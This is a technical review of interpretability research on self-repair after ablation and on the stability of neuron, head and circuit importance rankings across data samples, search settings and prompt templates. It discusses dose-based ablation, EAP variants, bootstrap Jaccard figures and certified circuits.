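In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a single explanation for self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some later units always oppose an earlier unit's signal in a fixed proportion, so their opposition shrinks when an ablation removes the signal. Removing a unit entirely cannot test this idea, because it gives only two measurements, one with the unit and one without, and both a gradual response and a sudden switch can fit them. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied how much of the signal they removed.

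Their prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner with the same subject and wording but a different final fact. Suppose a unit outputs $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ is what the two outputs share, and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$ is what distinguishes them. Replacing the unit's output on the first prompt with any value $v$ gives a dose of

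$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged. At 0, its output is halfway between its values on the two prompts and favours neither answer. At −1, the unit takes the value it has on the partner prompt, which is the full signal for the opposite answer. Doses below −1 give a stronger opposite signal than the partner prompt produces.

Zero, mean and resample ablation each give a dose on this scale that depends on the data. If a unit outputs 4 on a prompt and −2 on the partner, the midpoint is 1 and the contrast is −6, so zeroing the unit gives a dose of $2(1-0)/(-6) = -0.33$. If the partner's value is 3 instead, the midpoint is 3.5 and the contrast is −1, so zeroing gives a dose of $2(3.5-0)/(-1) = -7$.

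| Values on the pair | Midpoint | Contrast | Dose from zeroing | Dose from a dataset mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 1 | −6 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 4 and 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −7 | −5 |

The unit's output falls from 4 to 0 in both pairs, but the second pair gets a much larger dose because its values are so close together that a drop of 4 takes the output far past the partner's value. Mean ablation has the same problem. It is neutral on average in a balanced dataset, but Ahmad and colleagues recorded doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude for single pairs. Resample ablation with donors from the same task gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on whether the donor prompt has the same answer.

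### The straight-line law

In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two core neurons. Swapping the core's output with its value on the partner prompt removed 53–57% of the model's total preference for the right answers. They then held the core at various doses and measured how much a later unit contributed. The contribution $E$ is the part of the logit gap between right and wrong answers that disappears when the later unit gets its value from the partner prompt. The proposed law is a straight line:

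$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither answer. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a positive slope relays, which pass the signal on, and units with a negative slope counterweights, which oppose it.

One neuron in Qwen has an own term of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. According to the fitted line, it contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. An ablation at dose 0 would therefore raise its contribution by 1.16, which looks like repair even though the contribution still counts against the right answer. Some counterweights do support the right answer at negative doses, because the core then pushes towards the wrong one.

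Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later units, mostly neurons, on 478–598 pairs per model. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The paper describes the 68 as following the law, but the criterion tested only whether the slope differed from zero, not whether the response was linear.

To test the shape of the response, they fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then used it to predict new measurements at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. However, joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error relative to noise, and a curve through the original three points gave about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight between −1 and +1. It levels off beyond −1, so the law cannot predict the effect of a dose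 of −7.

A smooth response is evidence against a sudden switch, but it is weaker than it looks because each measurement is an average over hundreds of pairs. If a unit switched on suddenly at a different dose for each pair, the average could also rise smoothly.

If the slope is a fixed property of the network, it should be at least partly predictable from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads. This alignment had rank correlations of 0.55–0.82 with the size of the slope but did not predict its sign. It also correlated about equally well with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model, so it may reflect general importance on the task. The same units responded similarly in the models' base versions, which suggests that instruction tuning did not create the effect.

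The researchers also tested the IOI circuit, whose heads others had already identified. The core was now name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the two prompts in each pair had their names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was head 10.7, one of the two negative heads, with a slope of −0.89, seven times as large as the next. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also fixed the output of 10.7.

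Of the four backup heads that behave like name movers, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response to the core, 10.10 had a slope of only −0.018, and 9.0 cannot receive the core's signal because it is in the same layer. The law therefore works best on a head that opposes the name movers and explains little about the heads that most resemble replacements.

### Do backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues, who developed conditional co-ablation, describe backups as dormant units that an ablation activates. They found that the backups responded more as more of the name movers were removed, while matched random heads did not respond. With all the name movers removed, fixing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups does protect performance. But neither result counts against the dose account, because a counterweight would also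 change more as more of the signal disappeared, and fixing its output would also prevent the repair.

Rushing and Nanda give better evidence for switching on. They note that the IOI backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so copying is part of their normal behaviour. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the heads began copying names on IOI prompts too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the first head to perform a task also writes a signal that the task is done, and that a later head performs it if the signal is missing. They present this hypothesis as speculative and point out that some heads, such as induction heads, do not seem to be repaired at all.

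The two accounts partly overlap. A backup that the name movers normally suppress would have a negative slope and a positive own term, so it could fit the straight-line law and still become more active after an ablation. The accounts differ more clearly on a unit that is unaffected by the earlier unit's signal until that signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such a unit would be genuinely switching, and that their results do not rule it out.

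*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying almost entirely stopped opposing the answer, as the dose account predicts, and a separate backup response grew. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again opposed the answer less, but the backup heads' response barely changed or weakened slightly.

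So the backup response in that model depends on something other than direct input from the missing heads. It might still depend on a standing influence through intermediate units, since the experiment cut only the direct connections.

Released opposition probably explains the negative IOI heads and many late neurons, but the claim that it explains self-repair in general goes well beyond the evidence. Apart from the IOI test, the dose account rests on one true-or-false task, with the answer measured at a single token position. The researchers chose units whose weights visibly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. It is still unclear whether released opposition explains the backups that behave like name movers.

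### Three estimates of the LayerNorm effect

The studies seem to disagree about how much of self-repair is due to LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it in the three neurons they checked. When Gong and colleagues fixed LayerNorm's scaling factors at their normal values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, which leaves roughly a fifth for rescaling.

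These percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda compare the repair with the ablated head's direct effect, while the other two studies examine changes in particular later units. The interventions also differ. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's output with its partner's value does not necessarily do so, and a large dose can enlarge it. Ahmad and colleagues say their low figure does not apply to ordinary deletion.

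The effect of LayerNorm also depends on the behavioural measure, because rescaling changes a measure in proportion to its size. A 2% increase adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to the average IOI logit difference of 3.56. LayerNorm should therefore distort a ranking most when the researcher zeroes units and scores them by a single logit.

Holding the scaling factors fixed removes this source of error with little downside. When Gong and colleagues did so, their method separated the backup heads from other heads even better, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

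### Size-matched controls

An ablation also disturbs the network just by changing the residual stream, and some positions may be sensitive to any change of that size. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks process an image as a sequence and carry a running state from one part to the next.

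Mean-ablating a block in effect adds a vector to the residual stream. The size-matched control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so (3, −1, 0.5) might become (0.5, 3, −1). The shuffled vector is just as large and enters at the same place, but its direction is unrelated to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the control, the extra damage depends on the content that the ablation removed.

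Single blocks showed almost no such difference in absolute terms. In the smallest model, the average difference in accuracy over 50,000 images was 0.016 percentage points, and the control did slightly more damage. Ablating the top-ranked block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while the shuffled control lowered it by 1.29. Across the 12 blocks, the damage from ablation and the damage from the control had a rank correlation of 0.83, so perturbations that carried no information about what the blocks compute reproduced most of the ranking.

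Part of the reason is that single blocks in this model matter very little. The average loss was 0.34 points, which leaves little room for a large difference. Relative to the total damage, the content-specific part was about as large as in Swin-T, an attention-only classifier. Real ablations did up to 1.0 points more damage than their controls in Swin-T, and up to 4.2 points more in DeiT-Small, another attention-only model, so the test can detect an effect of content.

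Ablating all six attention blocks together, however, reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. As a control, shuffled changes to the same six blocks reduced performance by 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the corresponding single-block controls. The control used the same shuffle for every block in a stage, so changes that would normally reinforce each other still did. Across three model sizes and both types of block, joint ablation did 3.7–8.4 times as much damage as the separate ablations combined, compared with 1.4–2.5 times for the controls.

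For pairs of blocks, most of the extra damage did not depend on content. Kousar and Zia compared the four most strongly interacting pairs with controls that used a shared shuffle, and only one pair did significantly worse under real ablation than under the control.

Kousar and Zia interpret the group results as content-specific compensation. But they measured how much accuracy fell when blocks were removed together, not how each later block's contribution changed. Blocks that always carry overlapping information could produce the same pattern without responding to an ablation. The results are therefore good evidence of redundancy between blocks, but weaker evidence of self-repair.

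### Which units a ranking understates

Self-repair can change a ranking when later units restore a larger share of some units' direct effects than of others'. Suppose head P has a direct effect of 1.0 and later units restore 70% of it, while head Q has a direct effect of 0.5 and none of it is restored. Ablation gives P a score of 0.3 and Q a score of 0.5, so Q ranks first. If later units restored the same share of every unit's direct effect, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

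Ablation is most likely to underrate units in the middle and later layers that contribute strongly to the answer and have later units that oppose or replace them. Units that mainly pass information to later layers have little direct effect to restore, and self-repair in the last layer comes mostly from LayerNorm. An ablation ranking may therefore place an induction head above a name mover partly because the model repairs the loss of the name mover but not of the induction head.

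Rushing and Nanda think self-repair's effect on importance rankings is often tolerable. A few units usually matter far more than the rest, so they may stay near the top even if their scores fall a lot, and the main errors will involve borderline units. This seems reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is usually partial. The assumption is less safe on narrow tasks such as IOI, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues found name mover head 9.6 near the bottom of the removal ranking.

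The size of the error depends on the ablation method, partly because of LayerNorm. In the Pythia-160M head, zero ablation scaled up the remaining logits on more tokens than mean or resample ablation did. So a unit's score can fall because zeroing it shrank the residual stream, even if no later unit changed.

The dose is another reason, although its effect partly cancels. A fixed replacement value gives the two prompts of a pair opposite doses, so zeroing the unit with values 4 and −2 gives a dose of −0.33 on one prompt and +0.33 on the other. If the response is linear in the dose, its average over both prompts is the same as at dose 0, and zero and mean ablation would release the same amount of opposition. They can differ when doses fall outside the range from −1 to +1, where responses level off, or when the dataset contains more of one kind of prompt than the other.

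Even a single ablation method can give different doses to different units. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives to the IOI name movers, and found that 8% of pairs fell outside this range for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6. Researchers can calculate these doses from recorded activations before ablating anything, and can be more cautious about the ranks of units with many doses outside the range.

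## Rankings measured on new samples of the same task

Using more data reduces sampling noise, but not the distortions caused by the replacement value or by self-repair. A stable ranking requires more data when units' effects vary more between inputs or when their scores are closer together.

### From single prompts to averages

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by ablating edges on individual prompts from IOI and from the task of predicting a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. When they instead estimated the scores from gradients with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

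EAP always gives the same score for the same prompt. The extra variation arises because its gradient-based estimate of the effect is off by a different amount on each prompt, and these errors add to the real differences between prompts.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal for any one edge is weak and that finding stable circuits from a finite sample is precarious. Their conclusion is right for single prompts but overstated for averages. The standard error of an average over $n$ independent prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 1.6% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 3.2%.

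Errors this small can still swap edges with nearly equal scores. If two edges differ by 1% in their true average effect, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, a ranking from 1,000 prompts puts them in the wrong order 33% of the time with the smaller error and 41% with the larger one. Swaps are rarer if the same prompts push both scores up or down together, because the errors partly cancel. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove an error that EAP makes in the same direction on most prompts.

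### From averages to circuits

The cut-off used to turn scores into a circuit can make a small change in the scores look large. Suppose a circuit consists of the 20 highest-scoring edges. The first 14 score far above the rest, and the next 12 are practically tied for the last six places. Circuits computed from two datasets will then share the 14 leading edges and about three of the other six. With 17 edges in common, their Jaccard index is only 0.74, even though the edges they don't share have nearly the same scores as those they could have included instead.

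Pruning can magnify the effect. Circuit searches usually delete edges that no longer connect the input to the output, so when one edge falls below the cut-off, the search also deletes the edges that feed only into it.

### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits change in practice. They drew $n$ prompts with replacement from a dataset of $n$ prompts, so some prompts appeared several times and about 37% did not appear at all. They made 100 such datasets, ran the whole EAP-IG procedure on each and compared every pair of circuits. They also tried new datasets from the same generator and datasets with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index for each case.

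| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
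| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Only the GPT-2 small circuit for subject–verb agreement passes the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest, and it has only one edge. They recommend using at least 100 bootstrap datasets and adding a caveat to any circuit below the threshold. The Llama models, which are larger, did worse than GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference.

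The threshold is also harder for small circuits to pass. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by one substitution have an index of 0.75, and any circuit with fewer than nine edges fails after a single substitution. The Llama circuits for IOI had about seven edges under the usual settings. Two circuits of that size with an index of 0.39 share about four edges, which is poor agreement but perhaps not as bad as the index makes it look.

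### Why the bootstrap gives lower figures

Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changes the circuits more than replacing the dataset. Méloux and colleagues explain that the bootstrap mimics a small sample, so the average scores are sensitive to the exact mix of prompts. They say the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' wording or source.

This explanation seems incomplete. The average over a bootstrap dataset varies about as much as the average over a fresh dataset of the same size, so the figures in the first two columns should be similar.

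The bootstrap could still give a lower figure if the new datasets were larger, since their averages would be less noisy, or if the original dataset happened to contain a few prompts with extreme scores. Each bootstrap dataset would include those prompts a different number of times, while most new datasets would contain nothing like them.

The circuits' error rates suggest that the bootstrap and new-dataset conditions differed in something besides resampling. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time with bootstrap data and 15% of the time with new datasets. Resampling alone should make the circuits vary without making the typical circuit so much worse. The gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that circuits are more sensitive to resampling than to new data.

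The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is wider than in the overall averages.

Méloux and colleagues note that they tested only circuits from the EAP family, on three simple language tasks, and could compute exact scores only for GPT-2 small. They also note that their index counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

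### Overlaps below 0.1

Changing the search settings changes the circuit even when the data stay fixed. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, averaging gradients at the original and corrupted prompts, with no points in between, produced a nine-edge circuit. It shared one edge with the six-edge circuit that was most typical of the settings tried, for a Jaccard index of 0.071. The same model's circuits for subject–verb agreement overlapped much more, with indices of at least 0.53 relative to the typical circuit.

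A very low index can also come from a difference in circuit size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two-point method gave an IOI circuit of 448 edges, while the typical circuit had seven. Their index was 0.016, which is $7/448$, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one. Another setting gave 117 edges and an index of 0.042, which corresponds to five of the seven. These settings differ much more in how many edges they include than in which edges they rank highest.

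Some evidence suggests a stable core of edges. Méloux and colleagues built 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and the settings together. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. About half of these appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and the connection from the MLP in layer 10 to the output appeared in over 91%. So the method excludes mostly the same edges each time, but is much less consistent about which of the remaining few hundred it includes.

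### How a ranking settles with more data

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, tracked how neuron rankings change as the dataset grows. RACE scores neurons without ablating them. It splits the vector that an attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream into one contribution per neuron, then measures how much each contribution adds along the direction of the whole vector. These amounts sum to the vector's length, so each neuron gets a share of the layer's output. The score is a cautious estimate of the neuron's average share:

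$$\text{score}_j = \mu_j - t\,\sigma_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the estimated average share of neuron $j$ over all token positions in the data, $\sigma_j$ is the uncertainty of that average, and $t$ sets the level of caution. A neuron with a large but erratic contribution ranks below one with a slightly smaller, steadier contribution. Neurons whose score would be negative get zero.

The researchers ranked neurons in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using 378 Python programming problems. They took the top 1% of neurons in each layer, about 97 of the 9,728 in each MLP, and compared the lists from smaller sets of problems with the list from all 378. In the attention layers, a "neuron" is one coordinate of the concatenated head outputs.

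| Problems used | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, MLP neurons | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Jaccard index, attention neurons | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correlation from shared data alone | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The figures for the larger sets are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because every smaller set is part of the full one. If all neurons had the same true average and their scores differed only by noise, the average over $m$ examples would correlate at $\sqrt{m/N}$ with the average over the full set of $N$. The last row gives this correlation. It isn't directly comparable with the Jaccard index, but it shows how much of the agreement at 300 problems comes from using mostly the same data. Comparing two separate sets of 300 problems would be a better test.

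The result for ten problems is more informative, since those problems make up less than 3% of the data. An index of 0.58 means that the two lists share about 71 of 97 neurons. Each problem contributes about 260 token positions on average, which helps explain why ten problems are enough to recover most of the list. But positions within one solution are not independent, and a formula that treats them as independent will make $\sigma_j$ too small.

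A more stable list did not always have a more selective effect. The researchers zeroed the top MLP neurons, except those that also ranked high on encyclopedia text, and measured how specific the damage was to programming. Selectivity rose and fell as the number of problems increased across the smaller sets, and was highest with all 378 problems.

### Coarser units are steadier

Larger units tend to give more repeatable rankings than smaller ones. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied two models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that often contain nearly the same segment twice. The models had to predict a hidden amino acid in one copy and could use the other copy to do so. The researchers estimated importance with integrated gradients on 500 sequences, kept enough of the top-ranked heads and MLPs to reach a faithfulness of 85%,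 and then ranked the neurons within those MLPs. They ran the whole procedure five times, with new sequences each time, and counted the units that appeared in at least four of the five circuits.

| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| MLPs | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

The second number in each cell counts every unit that appeared in any of the five circuits. This makes the neurons look less stable than they are, because a unit that appears once by chance still raises the total. A single ESM-3 circuit kept about 2.8% of the model's neurons, and the recurring neurons make up 1.7% of the model's neurons, so roughly 60% of a typical circuit's neurons recurred. If the circuits had been random draws of the same size, we would expect fewer than one neuron to recur in four of the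 five.

Pomerants and colleagues suggest that some neurons matter only for particular examples, so the neurons selected depend partly on the sample of sequences. They also kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, which probably meant keeping some with almost no importance in certain layers. MLP rankings are probably also more stable than neuron rankings because an MLP's score combines the effects of thousands of neurons, so fluctuations in individual neurons partly cancel. Far more neurons than MLPs also have scores near the cut-off.

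Heads and whole MLPs are still not the better choice for every purpose. The protein circuits contained nearly every MLP, so agreement about which MLPs to include is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of how the model finds repeats. Neurons give a more specific account, but a researcher needs to collect more data before trusting it or keep only the neurons that recur. The recurring neurons overlapped by 84% with the most important ones in ESM-3 and 80% in ESM-C.

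### Rankings from a single generation

Rankings can fail almost completely when each comes from one piece of text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes start repeating an answer when asked for a long list. One model named most of the first 47 constellations correctly, then answered "Volans" for the remaining 41.

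To find the neurons responsible for looping, the researchers recorded a looping generation and estimated how zeroing each neuron would change the probability of the repeated token. The estimate is the neuron's activation times the gradient, summed over positions. They repeated this on six looping generations from each of two models, E4B and 31B, ranking the neurons of one layer each time.

| | E4B | 31B |
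|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, same prompt | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Top-100 overlap, same prompt | 0.097 | 0.205 |
| Spearman correlation, different prompts | 0.007 | 0.138 |
| Top-100 overlap, different prompts | 0.081 | 0.198 |

The overlaps are still well above chance, which would be at most 0.01 for layers of this size. But two generations from the same prompt agreed barely more than generations from different prompts, and in 31B the rank correlation was slightly lower for pairs from the same prompt. The layer whose removal affected the loop most was never the layer the researchers had originally chosen to edit.

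Part of the disagreement probably arises because separate generations can get stuck repeating different words, so the behavioural score measures a neuron's effect on a different token each time. These results are therefore only weak evidence that a ranking averaged over hundreds of loops would be equally unstable.

The unstable rankings were still useful for finding neurons to edit. Lazaridis and colleagues used them to pick candidates, tested many edits on complete generations and kept the best. Zeroing three neurons in E4B reduced the number of looping generations on new prompts and seeds from 18 of 96 to 2, and all five random edits of the same size did worse. In another model, 26B, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. The E4B result supports the edit, but it doesn't show that those three neurons are the main cause of looping.

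### When the parts change but the result does not

Researchers sometimes combine the selected units into one object, and that object can be more stable than the selection. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) build steering vectors from SAE features and add them to the residual stream to reduce a behaviour such as toxic language. They connect two features in neighbouring SAE layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. They then keep the 30 connections most specific to the target behaviour and, for each layer, average the directions of the features involved.

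Saadatinia and colleagues report that redrawing the example prompts left the vectors and their effect on behaviour unchanged. This is plausible even if some of the connections change, because the vectors are averages. Suppose a layer's vector is the average of ten directions of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 between every pair. If five of the ten are replaced with others of the same kind, the old and new lists have a Jaccard index of only 0.33. The two averages still have a cosine similarity of 0.91, because all the directions share a component that averaging preserves.

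Changing the number of connections had a similarly small effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors from 30 connections reduced toxicity by 0.229 and those from 100 reduced it by 0.242, although the larger selection involved three times as many features. Because the vector is stable, researchers can steer the model even with an unstable list of features, but they need a stable list to name the features responsible for toxicity.

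### Conductance-based scores

One way to make rankings more stable is to improve the gradient estimate. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which costs about as much as EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ equal steps. Let $x^k$ be the input after $k$ steps, $a^k$ the value of one activation at that point, and $M$ the behavioural measure. The two scores are

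$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

$$\text{CEAP:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

An edge's score is the sum of the scores of the many activations it carries. EAP-IG treats each activation as changing by the same amount at every step, while CEAP multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual change during that step. The two methods give the same score when activations change at a constant rate, but activations inside a network usually don't.

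The difference can change a ranking. Suppose the measure is $a^2 + 0.8\,b$, and let $t$ run from 0 to 1 as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the original. Activation $a$ equals $t^2$, so it starts slowly and then speeds up, while $b$ equals $t$. Both go from 0 to 1, so replacing $a$ with its corrupted value costs 1 and replacing $b$ costs 0.8. With very small steps, EAP-IG gives $a$ a score of

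$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and gives $b$ its correct score of 0.8, so it ranks $b$ first. CEAP gives $a$

$$\int_0^1 2t^2 \cdot 2t\,dt = 1$$

and ranks the two correctly.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks branches in the correct order whenever the measure is a sum of separate branches. Each branch's contribution then depends only on its own activations, so adding up gradient times movement along the path gives the exact change in that contribution. The conductance score therefore equals the exact effect of replacing the branch. Wu and colleagues also prove that integrated gradients lack this property.

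The proof assumes infinitely small steps and a network that is a sum of separate branches, and neither holds in practice. With five steps in the example above, CEAP scores $a$ at 0.74 and still ranks it below $b$. With ten steps, the score is 0.87 and the order is correct. Real networks are not sums of separate branches because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. The residual stream is a sum, however, which is why Wu and colleagues consider the property a minimum requirement for a good score.

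A stability test of CEAP and EAP-IG compared the circuits each method found on four random subsets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. The test covered four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the later-year task. It treated each sentence template separately because different templates can produce different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. The faithfulness check matters because a method could also become more stable by always choosing the same irrelevant edges.

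Better accuracy is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the theorem does not prove it, because it covers only the order of scores for a single pair of prompts, not how scores vary between prompts. Even perfect estimates would still show the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in exact scores. Each condition also had only four subsets, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

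### Certificates of stability

Another remedy keeps the scoring method but reports only the units that are still selected when the data changes. Certified Circuits does this by repeatedly subsampling the dataset and abstaining on neurons whose selection is unstable.

A simple procedure illustrates the mathematics behind this kind of guarantee. It keeps each example with probability $p$, runs the circuit search on the remaining examples, and records whether a given neuron is in the circuit. Many repetitions give an estimate of $q$, the probability that the neuron is in the circuit. The procedure includes the neuron if $q$ is clearly above one half, excludes it if $q$ is clearly below, and abstains otherwise.

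Now suppose that someone adds $r$ new examples to the dataset. A random subsample contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^r$, and in that case it has the same distribution as a subsample of the old dataset. The new probability $q'$ must therefore satisfy

$$q' \ge (1-p)^r\, q$$

As long as the right-hand side is above one half, the majority decision cannot change, whatever the new examples are. If $p$ is 0.1 and the neuron appears in 95% of subsamples, the decision stays the same after any six additions. If the neuron appears in 70%, the decision stays the same after any three. A similar argument applies to deletions, but the $q$ required for the same number of changes is slightly lower.

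This guarantee needs no assumptions about how the search works, and it holds even if an adversary picks the new examples. But with $p$ at 0.1, no neuron can have a certificate for more than six additions, even if it appears in every subsample. A fresh dataset of 1,000 prompts replaces all 1,000, so the certificate does not guarantee that the neuron would be selected again. A smaller $p$ allows more changes but gives each search less data. Because $q$ is estimated from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

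A certificate also doesn't show that a neuron matters. If a search always returned the first ten neurons in each layer, all of them would receive perfect certificates. A milder bias, such as a gradient estimate that overrates the same neuron on nearly every prompt, would have the same effect. Each certificate applies to one network, one replacement value and one behavioural measure, and changing any of these requires a new certificate.

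Abstaining can leave redundant neurons out of the certified circuit. If the search keeps whichever of two interchangeable neurons scores slightly higher on the current subsample, each will appear in about half of the circuits, and the method will abstain on both. The certified circuit will be stable, but a researcher should also test the uncertain neurons by removing them together.

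## Rankings measured on different wordings and tasks

A ranking can also change because the network performs the task differently on different inputs. If the network relies on some units for one wording and different units for another, the two rankings will differ no matter how many prompts are used to measure each.

### Circuits that depend on the template

Wu and colleagues, who developed CEAP, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in several sentence templates. They scored all of GPT-2 small's edges on each prompt alone, set the circuit size so that faithfulness was within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1 on average, and then compared every pair of circuits.

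The templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Noise in single-prompt scores cannot explain the split, because it would have lowered the overlap within each group too. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on IOI and the later-year task, and in Pythia-160M.

An average over such templates can be misleading. Suppose that five units have these (invented) scores on two equally common templates:

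| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Template 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Unit E ranks third on each template but first when importance scores are averaged across the two. The best two-unit circuit is A and B for the first template and C and D for the second. Picking the top two units by average score gives E and either A or C, which is not the best pair for either template.

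Second place is also unstable. If a share $p$ of the prompts uses the first template, A scores $p$ and C scores $1-p$, so their order depends on which template is more common in the sample. If templates are drawn at random, A and C are equally likely to rank second, even in a sample of a million prompts. Ranking the units separately for each template would reveal the problem.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also warn that interventions based on known templates may fail on new ones. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

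The warning is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Unlimited templates don't imply unlimited circuits, and the agreement templates produced only two clear groups.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models, in which most weights are zero, use the same circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase may only mean that each edge was used for more purposes.

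### The same heads with different signals

A model can also use the same units in different ways for two wordings. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what makes an attention head attend to a particular token. Their method splits the outputs of earlier units along the directions that the head's weights compare. It then removes the pieces, most important first, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and the method repeats this process for the heads that produced them.

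On indirect object identification (IOI), the circuits for single prompts formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, on smaller changes of wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. On versions of the task in four languages, the model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

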